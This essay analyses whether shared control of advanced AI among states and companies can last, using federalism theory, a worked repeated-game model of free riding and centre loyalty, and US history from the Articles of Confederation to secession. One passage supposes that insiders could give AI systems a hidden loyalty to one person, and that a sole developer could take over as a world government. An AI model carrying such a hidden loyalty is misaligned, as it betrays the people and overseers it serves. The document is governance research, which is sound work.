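# Can control over advanced AI stay shared? What the record of federations suggests

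## Who would share control of advanced AI, and how sharing can end

Distributed control of AI means that no single party can direct the most capable AI systems alone. The parties, here called the members, might be countries, companies or both. They would normally set up a common body to act for them, here called the centre, such as an agency or a jointly owned laboratory. No such arrangement exists, but there is a long record of political unions, in which states pool some powers and keep the rest, and research on why some of these unions last while others end in takeover or break-up.

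A union of this kind may last, centralise or fragment. It centralises if control passes to the centre or to one member, and it fragments if it splits into parties that each control their own systems without common rules. Either failure can lead to the other. Members who see the centre gaining power have a reason to leave while they still can, and a strong member who sees the union breaking up may decide to take it over before it does.

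Unions that last also change a great deal. In *Designing Federalism*, Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova (2004) point out that since 1800 the United States has moved to direct election of senators and acquired a national income tax and a central bank, yet most people would still call it stable, apart from its civil war. They settle for a loose test, that a stable union adapts fairly peacefully under rules it already had. A union with an active secession movement or a military coup fails this test. By the same standard, an AI union could admit members, reassign votes or widen the centre's powers and still count as lasting, provided the members had accepted the procedure beforehand.

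### What there is to share

A union would have four things to divide, and each raises different problems. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. A copy of the weights works as well as the original and can't be recalled. If one member holds the only copy, the other owners have no way to use the weights without its cooperation. Giving every member a copy solves that, but then any member can leave the union and keep the weights. Chips and data centres, by contrast, are bulky, use a lot of electricity and have to be located in some country, which can seize them. A union can reduce that risk by spreading them across countries so that no host has enough on its own.

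Members can also use votes and vetoes to share decisions about when to start a training run, how large to make it and who may use the result. Income is easier to split than the weights, the chips or the decisions, but it is the weakest form of sharing, because a member with a right to revenue and no control over the other three depends on somebody else choosing to pay.

States could share these things with other states, and companies with other companies, or states and companies could hand some of them to a common body. Mixtures are likely. For example, a group of governments might leave the weights with one company, keep a veto over new training runs, and take a percentage of the profits.

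### Federation, confederation, alliance

The political scientist William Riker gave the usual definition of a federation in 1964, which Filippov and colleagues quote. Under this definition, two levels of government rule the same territory and population, each level can act on its own authority in at least one field, and something, usually a constitution, guarantees each level's independence in its own field. In AI, the centre might decide alone on training runs above a certain size and the members alone on smaller ones, with a court, a veto or a technical lock to enforce this division.

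A confederation has a weaker centre than a federation. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists its typical features: members may legally leave, they can veto many central decisions, the centre exercises only the authority they delegate, and it has no tax base or electorate of its own. Its decisions also bind member governments rather than binding their citizens directly. A federal centre could therefore order the operator of a data centre to halt an AI training run, while a confederal one would have to ask the operator's government to give the order, and wait for it to act. An alliance is looser still, because states only promise each other certain conduct, such as mutual defence, and have no authority over one another.

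Filippov and colleagues doubt that any definition sorts states cleanly into these categories. They report that regional and local governments received 52% of government revenue in Canada in 1997, 33% in Germany and 15% in Malaysia, all of which are federations. In Spain, which does not call itself a federation, the share was 19%, more than in Malaysia. For an AI union, the label will matter less than who can veto, who pays and who can leave.

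The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes federations by how they began. Some, such as Belgium and Spain, were unitary states that gave restless regions more power to keep them from leaving. Others, such as Switzerland and Australia, formed when separate units pooled powers for security or prosperity. An AI union would be of this second, "coming together" kind, whose founders typically write the rules to constrain the centre because each has independence to lose.

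### The two dilemmas of federalism

Constraining the centre can leave it too weak to hold the union together. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, describe two dilemmas that every federal system faces. A centre that is too strong can overpower its members, while one that is too weak cannot stop free riding, in which a member takes the benefits of the union but withholds its own contribution. Enough free riding makes the union fall apart. In an AI union, a free rider might keep back chips it had pledged, or enjoy the safety of everyone else's restraint while secretly training a larger model of its own.

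Easing one dilemma worsens the other. To catch free riders, the centre needs inspectors, access to data centres and money that members cannot cut off. To deter them, it needs a penalty heavy enough to hurt the largest member, which would otherwise ignore it. A centre with that much power can hurt a small member even more. Inspectors who read training logs to look for cheating also learn the member's trade secrets, and a remote switch that can halt a forbidden training run can also halt a permitted one. If members take these powers away to protect themselves, they also become free to cheat.

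A union can break up because its centre is too strong. De Figueiredo and colleagues apply their model to modern Russia and suggest that a stronger centre extracts more from the regions, until the regions gain nothing by taking part. A union that looks dangerously centralised may therefore be close to losing its members.

*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo 2005) takes up Riker's problem of how to give the centre enough authority to provide common goods and police the members, but not so much that it usurps everything. It argues that the arrangement must be self-enforcing, meaning that every party prefers to keep it, given what the others would do if that party broke it. Stating the exact conditions requires a formal model, but Filippov and colleagues explain the intuition that a constitutional clause cannot guarantee its own enforcement, and becomes a "parchment barrier" where politicians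 have no incentive to uphold it.

### Who holds what in late 2026

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the strongest public models. Control among them is closer to fragmented than distributed, because each can direct only its own models and they share no governing body. All three answer to the US government, though, which makes the United States the obvious dominant member of any union, meaning a member so much more capable than the rest that it can rival the centre.

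Chinese developers come next, and they also make the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It is hard to say how far behind they are. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) estimated the American lead at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine. Chinese companies had kept up by smuggling Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, and training their own models on the outputs of American ones, but in November 2026 the US government and the American laboratories acted against all three practices.

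The gap in hardware is far wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. It estimates that the site has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye both write for the research group Epoch AI. The group's data page on the site, *Huawei Horinger*, lists its capacity as equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies more than a million for Colossus 2. The page projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 by early 2028, with its power supply roughly doubling.

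Total chip output is a better measure of the gap between the United States and China than a comparison of two sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The main current bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI chip. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. China is months behind in models, but its chip output is many times smaller, so its bargaining position in a union would depend heavily on whether the union set out to share models or chips.

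A third group of countries has few leading models but makes products that every frontier developer needs. The Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, Japanese firms supply other essential equipment and materials, Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. These countries could slow everyone else down, but only after a delay, because refusing to sell machines would reduce the supply of chips in later years without affecting the chips already in use.

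Some of these suppliers have begun to align with Washington. In November 2026 ten countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort to combat unauthorised transfer or misuse of the technology. Its declared purpose is to keep AI out of the wrong hands, which is different from deciding jointly how authorised users may use it.

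### The Paris Call

The broadest recent attempt to bring governments and AI companies under common commitments is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which President Emmanuel Macron of France convened. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states the premise of shared control, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The signatories' promises are modest. They will work towards a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results. Developers will install mechanisms to shut down their own models during both training and use.

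In the Dutch government's copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". On serious incidents, the signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

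The list of signatories differs between published versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for nine states, but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The Canadian page describes the declaration as still open to new endorsements, which explains the added states but not the missing company. The French and Dutch texts also include verification among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian text does not, a difference relevant to the study of federations.

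OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Call. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The Call does not meet Riker's criteria for a federation, because it creates no second level of government with its own area of authority. It is not a confederation either, because every signatory keeps control of its model weights, chips and decisions, and would lose little beyond some goodwill by withdrawing.

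### Should control be shared at all?

Whether sharing can last is separate from whether it is desirable. The Soviet Union survived for some seventy years, and Filippov and colleagues remark that they have little interest in finding institutions that would have kept it going. An arrangement may also be good for all its members but impossible to keep.

The case for sharing control rests on what a sole controller could do. The argument is usually about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do. Some writers think the first developer of AGI could become a world government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project could keep its best systems to itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. It also argues that insiders could more easily give those systems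 a secret loyalty to one person, since few outsiders would have the expertise to expose it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that rivals who expect one side to take over may attack before it can.

One argument for concentrating control of advanced AI is that competing projects have a reason to hurry and skimp on safety, while a project without close rivals can stop at the critical moment without being overtaken. One set of weights may also be easier to guard than several. The more parties have systems that can design weapons or attempt a takeover, the more likely one of them is to use them that way. Policing all of these parties might require surveillance so thorough that it would concentrate power anyway.

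Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively opposes a single Western AI project, though it calls the question very unclear. It argues that regulation could temper a race between Western companies, whereas a merger might push China to speed up and try harder to steal the model weights. But this argument compares one project with several, which is a separate question from how many parties share control. Ten governments could share control of one laboratory, while ten laboratories without common rules would be fragmented. A joint laboratory could in principle offer the slower pace and tighter security of a single project without giving any one party command of it.

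Forethought doubts such designs because the people in charge of a single project could abandon its internal checks and balances, which are a matter of policy, more easily than separate projects could stop competing for survival. It asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. If nothing would, members who pooled their chips in a joint laboratory would have helped build the sole controller they were trying to avoid.

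## A model of when a union enforces itself

A powerful centre respects its checks, if at all, because of what it would lose by ignoring them. The same holds for a member tempted to cheat. De Figueiredo, who developed the theory with Barry Weingast, models both temptations in one repeated game and asks when nobody gains by breaking the rules. The answer depends on how much the centre's services are worth, how hard it can punish, and what a member loses by leaving. A version simple enough to work by hand shows how these factors interact.

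### Cooperation without a centre

Suppose at first that there is no centre. Each period, say a year, each of n members decides whether to put 1 unit into a common pool. Cooperation multiplies the pool by a factor b, and all members share the result equally, including any that contributed nothing. The factor b is larger than 1, so everyone gains if everyone contributes, but smaller than n, so each member would do better to keep its own unit. In an AI union, the unit might be a block of chips for a joint laboratory, or the profit a member gives up by not training a larger model. The factor b is the value of the shared research or the added safety, relative to what the members gave up.

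If all members pay, each gains b − 1 per period. If only one member withholds its unit, it still receives b(n − 1)/n from what the others paid. With b = 1.5 and six members, a member gains 1.25 by cheating, compared with 0.5 by paying. If the members play only once, all of them cheat and the pool stays empty.

Repetition helps because members can make their future payments depend on what the others have done, a plan that game theorists call a trigger strategy. In the harshest version, everyone pays until somebody fails to, and after that nobody ever pays again. A cheat then gets one good period and nothing afterwards. How much this threat deters depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next period relative to this one. A gain of b − 1 in every period is worth (b − 1)/(1 − d) today, so members keep paying if

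(b − 1)/(1 − d) ≥ b(n − 1)/n

which rearranges to

d ≥ (n − b)/(b(n − 1)).

With b = 1.5, three members need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and six members need at least 0.6. Cooperation is harder in larger groups because a member that withholds its unit reduces its own share by less. When bd is below 1, a group can have at most b(1 − d)/(1 − bd) members and still cooperate. With b still at 1.5, raising d from 0.6 to 0.65 raises this limit from six members to 21. Once bd reaches 1, any number of members can cooperate.

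A party might have a low discount factor for many reasons. A government may expect to lose the next election, or a company may be short of cash. Anyone who thinks AGI will arrive soon and settle the contest will put little weight on what happens afterwards. The discount factor also includes the chance that the union survives to the next period. If the union has a one-in-five chance of ending each year for reasons outside the members' control, d cannot exceed 0.8.

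The length of a period also matters, because it represents how long a cheat can enjoy its gain before the others respond. Suppose members value a unit next year at half of a unit today. If they discover cheating only after a year, d is 0.5 and at most three of them can cooperate. If they discover it within three months, d rises to about 0.84 and any number can cooperate. Faster detection can therefore make up for impatience, at least when members can respond as soon as they detect cheating.

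*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges the stability of AI agreements by how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race, and notes that a side that detects a defection can immediately abandon the agreement too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies trigger strategies to competition in AI but treats lasting cooperation there as a hypothesis, since the players may not be patient enough, or may not detect and punish breaches well enough.

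### Adding a centre

If members could see every breach and bd were at least 1, they could deter breaches without a centre. A centre is useful when breaches are hard to see, because it can employ inspectors. It may also get more out of the pool than the members could separately, for example by running one large cluster of chips instead of ten small ones.

Now each member is supposed to pay its unit to the centre. If a member doesn't pay, inspectors catch it with probability q, and the centre fines it an amount f. Holding back saves the member 1 unit, so members pay if q × f is at least 1. If the inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine must be worth at least four units. In an AI union, q might be the chance of finding an undeclared data centre, and f the value of a year's lost access to the joint laboratory's models. If the fine is zero, members hold back however good the inspectors are.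 The American national government was roughly in this position in the 1780s. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010) report in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* that it had no means to punish states that shirked.

In this version, either every member contributes in full or nobody contributes. The political scientist Jenna Bednar gets a messier and probably more realistic result. *Federalisms* (Bednar 1997) shows that governments can sustain full compliance if they see each other's actions perfectly, and argues that uncertainty brings the cheating back, even among members with identical interests. *Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) gives an example in which two states and a central government see only a noisy signal of total cheating, and punish when it crosses a threshold. Small breaches barely move the signal, so each government holds back a ninth of its contribution.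 Noise still pushes the signal over the threshold in about one period in eighteen. An AI union that estimated its members' training runs from their electricity use would probably also tolerate some cheating and occasionally punish members who had done nothing unusual.

The centre can also be tempted to cheat, by keeping everything it collects. Suppose it spends a share x of each unit on the members, who receive bx, and keeps 1 − x for itself. For members to gain from the union, x must be at least 1/b. A loyal centre keeps 1 − x from each member in every period, which is worth (1 − x)/(1 − d) today. A disloyal centre keeps the full unit from each member once, and then they all leave. The centre therefore does at least as well by staying loyal only if x is no more than d.

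The centre must therefore return a share x of each contribution that is between 1/b and d, which is possible only if bd is at least 1. With b = 1.5 and d = 0.8, x must be between 0.67 and 0.80. Even on the best terms for members, the centre keeps a fifth of what they contribute, because if it kept less, it would gain more by seizing their contributions. For a joint AI laboratory, x is the share of chips, model access and revenue that it passes on, and its managers can use the rest for their own purposes. If the founders tried to leave the managers nothing, the managers would have nothing to lose by seizing the contributions.

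Fines also give the centre an incentive to fine members that have paid, because it keeps the money. Members can deter this by refusing to pay anything once the centre fines a member that the inspectors did not catch. This works only if all members can see the inspectors' findings, which is a reason for inspectors to report to the members as well as to the centre.

### The cost of leaving

So far members could leave for nothing. In practice a member that leaves may lose assets or face punishment, and the total of such losses is its exit cost, c. A member on bad terms will stay as long as its losses from staying, added up over time, are smaller than c. The lowest share it will accept therefore falls from 1/b to

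(1 − c(1 − d))/b.

With b = 1.5, d = 0.8 and an exit cost of 2 units, the minimum drops from 0.67 to 0.40. At 0.40, a member contributes 1 unit and gets back 0.6, losing 0.4 in every period. At this discount factor, the present value of those losses is 2 units, which equals the exit cost.

A country would have a high exit cost if it had closed its own laboratories, moved its chips to a shared site abroad and built its public services on the joint model. A country that kept its own chips and a copy of the weights might have an exit cost of 0.5, and would leave if its share were below 0.60. A centre that can set terms separately for each member has a strong reason to give the second country more. The members least able to leave would then give up most of what is needed to keep the centre loyal.

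Members get worse terms if the centre itself collects what a leaver loses, for instance by keeping its chips. The centre then gains from robbing the members and gains again when they leave, so it needs a larger cut to stay loyal. The largest share it will return to members falls from d to 1 − (1 + dc)(1 − d), which is 0.48 when c = 2. Members would then get back 0.72 for each unit they put in. Since no division that the centre would honour leaves them better off than staying out, a member that foresaw this would not join. With these values of b and d, members gain from joining only if the exit cost is below about 0.83. Huysmans (2018) uses similar reasoning to explain why states entering a federation may insist on a right to leave.

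Members cannot simply keep the exit cost low, because many of the powers that make a centre useful also raise that cost. Moving chips to one site allows larger training runs, but it also gives the centre control of the chips. The table gives invented values for four designs, with d = 0.8 and a centre that collects the exit costs.

| What the centre can do | b | c | Most it will return | Member's gain per period |
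|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect members' own data centres | 1.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Also hold some of their chips | 2.0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Hold most chips and the only weights | 2.2 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Hold everything and punish leavers | 2.3 | 3 | 0.32 | −0.26 |

Members who wrote the rules would choose the second design. If the centre wrote them, it would prefer the third, because it keeps 0.52 of each unit instead of 0.36 and the members still gain just enough to join. Countries offered ready-made terms for joining a leading laboratory's project should therefore look closely at what they would have to leave behind if they quit.

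Leaving should still cost something. The rule about fines assumed that the centre could collect them, but a member can refuse to pay and quit. With b = 1.5, a return of 0.80 and free exit, the future benefits of membership are worth only 0.8 to a member that the inspectors have just caught, so it would leave rather than pay a larger fine. Cheating saved it a full unit, so fines cannot deter it even if the inspectors catch every cheat. If they catch half, the fine has to be 2 units and the exit cost at least 1.2, which is already more than members would accept if the centre kept it.

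Bednar arrives at the same worry using a model in which governments police one another. An exit option much worse than the union does no harm, because no member would use it, and one better than a thriving union is worth taking. Problems arise when exit is worse than the union in normal times but better than enduring a period of punishment. Members then have to soften their punishments to keep each other from leaving, so compliance falls and all of them end up worse off. If the exit option is slightly better still, no stable union is possible, even though every member would gain from one. Bednar advises members who value their union more than exit to make exit as unattractive as they can.

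That is sound advice for equal members who punish each other, but it is risky where a separate centre can use the members' dependence to impose worse terms on them. Making the penalty for leaving depend on the reason could secure some of both benefits. A member that quits after inspectors catch it cheating could forfeit the chips it has pledged, while one that quits because the centre broke the rules could take its chips home. But someone would have to decide which of the two had happened.

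### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Members can restrain the centre only if enough of them stop paying at the same time, so they have to agree on what the centre must not do. In the example with free exit, any return between 0.67 and 0.80 can last. If one member insists on 0.80 and the rest will put up with 0.67, the centre can offer the rest 0.67 without consequences. The first member then has to accept a bad bargain or be the only one to stop paying.

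de Figueiredo argues that a federal constitution can solve this problem by giving members a shared trigger. Chen and Ordeshook (1994), in *Constitutional Secession Clauses*, explain when the wording of a constitution can matter at all. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. If a society had only one, self-interest would lead there anyway and the constitution would be "mere window dressing". If it has several, a constitution can make one of them the obvious choice, because each party expects the others to follow it. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *Endogenous Institutions*, apply the idea to law in general, which they think developed its distinctive structure partly to coordinate beliefs so that people can enforce rules without a central enforcer.

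In the example, members gain 0.20 each per period if they agree to leave whenever the return drops below 0.80, and nothing if they tolerate 0.67. At 0.67 the union as a whole also produces less, because the centre's cut never goes through the multiplication that makes cooperation worthwhile.

An AI union would need rules whose breach every member can recognise at about the same time, such as "Every member receives a new model on the same day". "Members shall have fair access" is too vague. So is the Paris Call's promise of outside evaluation "where appropriate", because two signatories could honestly disagree about whether a developer had broken it. Even a clear rule offers little protection if the centre can break it against one member at a time. The others still receive their share and may prefer not to object, unless each expects the rest to treat a breach against one as a breach against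 all.

*Government Clubs and Constitutions* doubts that constitutions can restrain governments in this way. It argues that private clubs keep to their constitutions because somebody earns the revenue that compliance brings, because clubs compete, and because people can choose the club that suits them. Governments lack these features, though federalism makes them somewhat more like clubs. A union of AI companies might resemble a club at its founding, when rival laboratories would still take a dissatisfied member. If the union later controlled all the leading models, its members would no longer have that competition to protect them, and they would need it more than before.

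### What the model leaves out

This game assumes that every period is like the last and that a centre that robs its members earns nothing afterwards. Those assumptions fit a government that depends on next year's taxes fairly well, but a laboratory that seizes chips and weights can go on using them. If it earns an amount r per former member in each period after a seizure, the most it will return while the union lasts falls from d to d(1 − r). With b = 1.5, d = 0.8 and free exit, no division satisfies both sides once r exceeds one sixth. The members' threat to leave works only while the centre needs them, and a laboratory whose AI systems do most of its research may need them very little.

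The model also keeps the members equally strong, whatever they do. In AI, a lead may grow, because better models help to build the next ones. A member that falls behind may then have less reason to keep cooperating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this. In the experiment, 338 people played a race in pairs, choosing safe or unsafe development each round. The unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. After five rounds, each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

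In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The opponent's previous move was a more reliable predictor, since players tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. The researchers found both patterns in exploratory work, after their preregistered hypotheses about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it had failed. The responses to an opponent's move fit the trigger strategies fairly well, while the evidence that falling behind matters is weaker. Governments may also behave differently from volunteers in a laboratory.

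Cheating in the simple game also takes a single period, with no preparation. A real defector could spend years hiding chips and then move quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in frontier AI as a game between two countries. Both stop advancing, but the number of chips in the world keeps growing, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. As the time left to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter a breakout, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In the paper's illustrative scenario, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. The model does show that an agreement can stop enforcing itself even though nobody has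 broken it or become less patient.

Finally, the worst a member can do in the model is stop paying or leave. An exit cost can include the expected damage from a war over secession, but no member can strike first, destroy a rival's data centres or make it impossible for the others to retaliate. A member that could do any of these would not have to fear the end of cooperation, so the trigger strategies would not deter it. The prospect of such an attack can also break a bargain long before the attack is possible, because a member that expects to become much stronger cannot easily commit to not using its strength.

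## The United States, 1781 to 1865: from free riding to a war over secession

The thirteen American states that declared independence from Britain in 1776 first governed their union under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in March 1781. Congress, the only central body, had to pay for the common defence and the war debt but could not tax anyone. It sent each state a request for money, called a requisition, and the state's legislature decided whether and how to raise it. A state that did not pay faced no fine, so it had the same reason to withhold money as a member of the model union whose centre cannot punish.

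### What the states paid

Congress had already used requisitions to fund the war, with poor results. *Towards Fiscalization of the European Union* (Woźniakowski, 2016) reports that between November 1777 and October 1779 Congress asked for $95 million and received $54.7 million, or 58%, in a paper currency that was rapidly losing value. Three more calls between August 1780 and March 1781 brought in $1.6 million of the $10.6 million requested, or 15%. *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (Johnson, 2005) reports that in 1786 Congress demanded $3.8 million and collected $663. That year was unusually bad, and some estimates of the share paid before 1787 run as high as two-thirds. Congress could also borrow, but lenders wanted to know how it would repay them, and it could not predict what the states would send.

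Poverty explains only part of this. Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, finds that when the war ended the states were better able to raise money but less willing to hand it over. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) uses records of the soldiers each state supplied and concludes that, with one caveat, states contributed when the Continental army was protecting their own interests. This may help explain why they became less willing to pay after the British left, when there was much less to protect.

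Default also spread from state to state. Oliver Ellsworth, whom Dougherty quotes, observed that states which had been paying stopped when they saw that they were bearing the whole burden. Under a trigger strategy, the prospect of everyone stopping is supposed to keep members paying. Here so many states had already stopped that this prospect deterred nobody and gave the remaining payers a reason to quit. James Madison's *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, which he wrote in April 1787, puts the states' failure to pay at the top of its list and describes it as an evil found in every similar confederacy.

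Massachusetts tried to pay its share of Congress's request for money and faced a rebellion. Williamson (2021), in *Taxation and the Origins of the Constitution*, describes how Congress asked the states for $3 million in 1785 and some said outright that they would not collect it. Massachusetts decided to pay its part, along with its own debts, through the heaviest direct tax in gold and silver coin it had ever imposed. Farmers who had no coin closed the courthouses, and in January 1787 they marched on the federal armoury at Springfield in what became known as Shays's Rebellion. The state put the rebellion down, but in April voters removed 74% of the legislators, and the new legislature imposed no state taxes that year. A government that held back its own AI companies while other members cheated could face similar anger at home.

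*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation? It Just Ain't So!* argues that Congress's difficulty in raising money was a benefit of the system. The argument has some merit, since in the model the members' ability to stop paying keeps the centre loyal. But the threat restrains a centre only if members keep paying while it behaves well, and the American states withheld money whatever Congress did.

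### A tax that one state could block

Congress tried twice to get an income of its own. In 1781 it proposed a 5% duty on imports, which required an amendment to the Articles of Confederation and therefore the consent of all thirteen states. Rhode Island refused, objecting that the duty would fall more heavily on trading states, that Congress could spend the money on anything for as long as it liked, and that the collectors would answer only to Congress.

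The second proposal, of April 1783, met most of these objections. The text, which the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) reproduces in *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), limits the duties to 25 years and their revenue to paying the war debt. The states would appoint the collectors, though only Congress could dismiss them. The plan would take effect only after every state had accepted it, and from then on no state could withdraw alone. By 1786 every other state had agreed, but the plan failed because New York refused.

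Because unanimity was required, even a state that contributed little could block a measure. In the same request, Congress asked the states for another $1.5 million a year, and Rhode Island's quota was about 2% of that. New York had a particular reason to refuse, because it already taxed goods entering through its harbour, including those bound for other states. New Jersey complained that its people were paying these taxes to New York and Pennsylvania, and Johnson reports that New Jersey rejected its whole requisition for that reason.

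Bednar, whose theory of federations grew out of problems like these, distinguishes three ways of violating a division of power. A member shirks when it fails to do its part, as the states did when they underpaid Congress's requisitions. It shifts burdens when it makes other members bear its costs, as New York did by taxing imports bound for New Jersey. The centre encroaches when it takes over decisions that belong to the members. In an AI union, a member might shirk by withholding chips, or shift burdens by approving a dangerous training run when it would keep the profits but an accident would harm everyone. The centre might encroach by deciding which models a member's hospitals could use.

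### What changed in 1787

Congress could have asked for the power to punish states that did not pay. Alexander Hamilton called coercing them "one of the maddest projects that was ever devised", since several would default together and enforcement would mean civil war. Bednar (2008) argues more generally in *The Safeguards of Federalism* that retaliation between governments does too much damage to work against minor breaches and can quickly escalate. If a state paid nine-tenths of its quota, for example, a blockade of its ports would cost the other states far more than the missing tenth. States would know this, so the threat of a blockade would do little to deter them from paying slightly less than they owed.

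The Constitution drafted in 1787 avoided the problem by letting the federal government tax people directly. Customs officers could collect duties from merchants at the ports without going through the state legislatures. Within a decade, according to Woźniakowski's *Fiscal Unions* (2022), the federal government was raising six times as much from the tariff as the states had. Import duties supplied more than 90% of its revenue until the Civil War. The drafters also dropped the unanimity rule. Once nine states had accepted the Constitution, it would take effect among those that had, so Rhode Island could stay out but not stop the others.

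It is surprising that the states gave up so much so soon after fighting a war over taxes imposed from London. Woźniakowski attributes this to fear. War debts had forced most states to spend at least two-thirds of their tax revenue on repayment, and after Shays's Rebellion their leaders thought similar revolts might destroy the union. A federal government with its own income could take over the debts and let the states cut taxes. Williamson's less flattering explanation is that wealthy politicians wanted to weaken state legislatures that had given in to farmers' demands for tax relief and paper money. Both explanations are plausible, and in both the people who negotiated the new federal government expected to gain from it.

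They also had some protection against it. Each state, however small, got two senators, and Congress could legislate only on subjects listed in the Constitution. Even an opponent of the Constitution, writing as "Brutus", accepted a federal import duty, because a rate set too high would encourage smuggling and reduce revenue. According to Williamson, Southern leaders feared a federal tax on slaves heavy enough to force abolition, and also secured limits on federal taxes on wealth and extra representation for the slave states. The extra seats came from counting three-fifths of the enslaved population, none of whom could vote.

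### South Carolina against the tariff

The import duty had reassured the states, but it led to the first major test of the new system. In 1828 Congress sharply raised duties to protect manufacturers, most of them in the North, and in 1832 it only partly reversed the increase. South Carolina exported cotton and bought manufactured goods, so it paid more for the benefit of factories elsewhere. Its leaders called this encroachment. They accepted that Congress could tax imports to raise money, but not to favour an industry.

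In November 1832 a state convention declared both laws void in South Carolina from the following February, a step known as nullification, and threatened to secede if the federal government used force. President Andrew Jackson answered that no state could annul a federal law and that disunion by armed force was treason. He reinforced the forts in Charleston harbour and prepared to collect the duties from there. Under the Articles, a state could default by doing nothing, but South Carolina now had to physically obstruct federal officers, which was much more dangerous.

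South Carolina also had to act alone. Several southern legislatures disliked the tariff but condemned nullification, so the states had no shared view of what counted as a breach. On 2 March 1833 Jackson signed two laws. The Force Act authorised him to use troops to collect the duties, and a compromise tariff cut most rates in stages to about 20% by 1842. South Carolina withdrew its nullification of the tariff, which left the Force Act unneeded, and then nullified that Act to save face.

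Since the threat and the concession came together, it is hard to know which worked, but each probably made the other more effective. South Carolina could retreat without losing everything, and Congress could lower the duties without appearing to surrender. A tariff suits this kind of settlement because the parties can agree on a rate between the ones they want. But the compromise left open whether a state could leave the Union, and South Carolina learned that its own threats could win lower duties.

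### Why promises about slavery stopped working

By 1860 almost four million people were enslaved in the United States. Their market value was around $3 billion, by common estimates more than that of all the country's railways and factories. The bargain of 1787 had protected slavery and so harmed people who had no say in the bargain. That protection depended on the slave states having enough votes to block federal action against slavery.

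For three decades after 1820, Congress kept the number of free and slave states roughly equal, which gave each side about the same number of votes in the Senate. California's admission as a free state in 1850 ended the balance. Minnesota and Oregon followed, and by 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states. The more populous free states already controlled the House of Representatives. In November 1860, Abraham Lincoln, a Republican, won the presidency without carrying any slave states.

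Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed but to keep it out of the western territories. The slave states expected every new state to be free, northern states to go on refusing to return people who had escaped, and a hostile president to appoint judges and postmasters in the South, though they did not expect immediate abolition. South Carolina's December 1860 declaration of its reasons for leaving the Union complains at length about the escapes and predicts a war on slavery that would continue until slavery ended throughout the country.

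Abolition was not imminent. A constitutional amendment needs three-quarters of the states, so 15 slave states voting together could have blocked abolition until there were 45 free states. Alexander Stephens of Georgia, later vice-president of the Confederacy, at first pointed out that Lincoln would not even control Congress if the southern members kept their seats. But waiting would leave the slave states with fewer votes and fewer allies, so they had a reason to secede while they were still strong, even though Lincoln had not yet acted against them. This is the problem of a power shift, in which a change in relative strength undermines a bargain that both sides once accepted.

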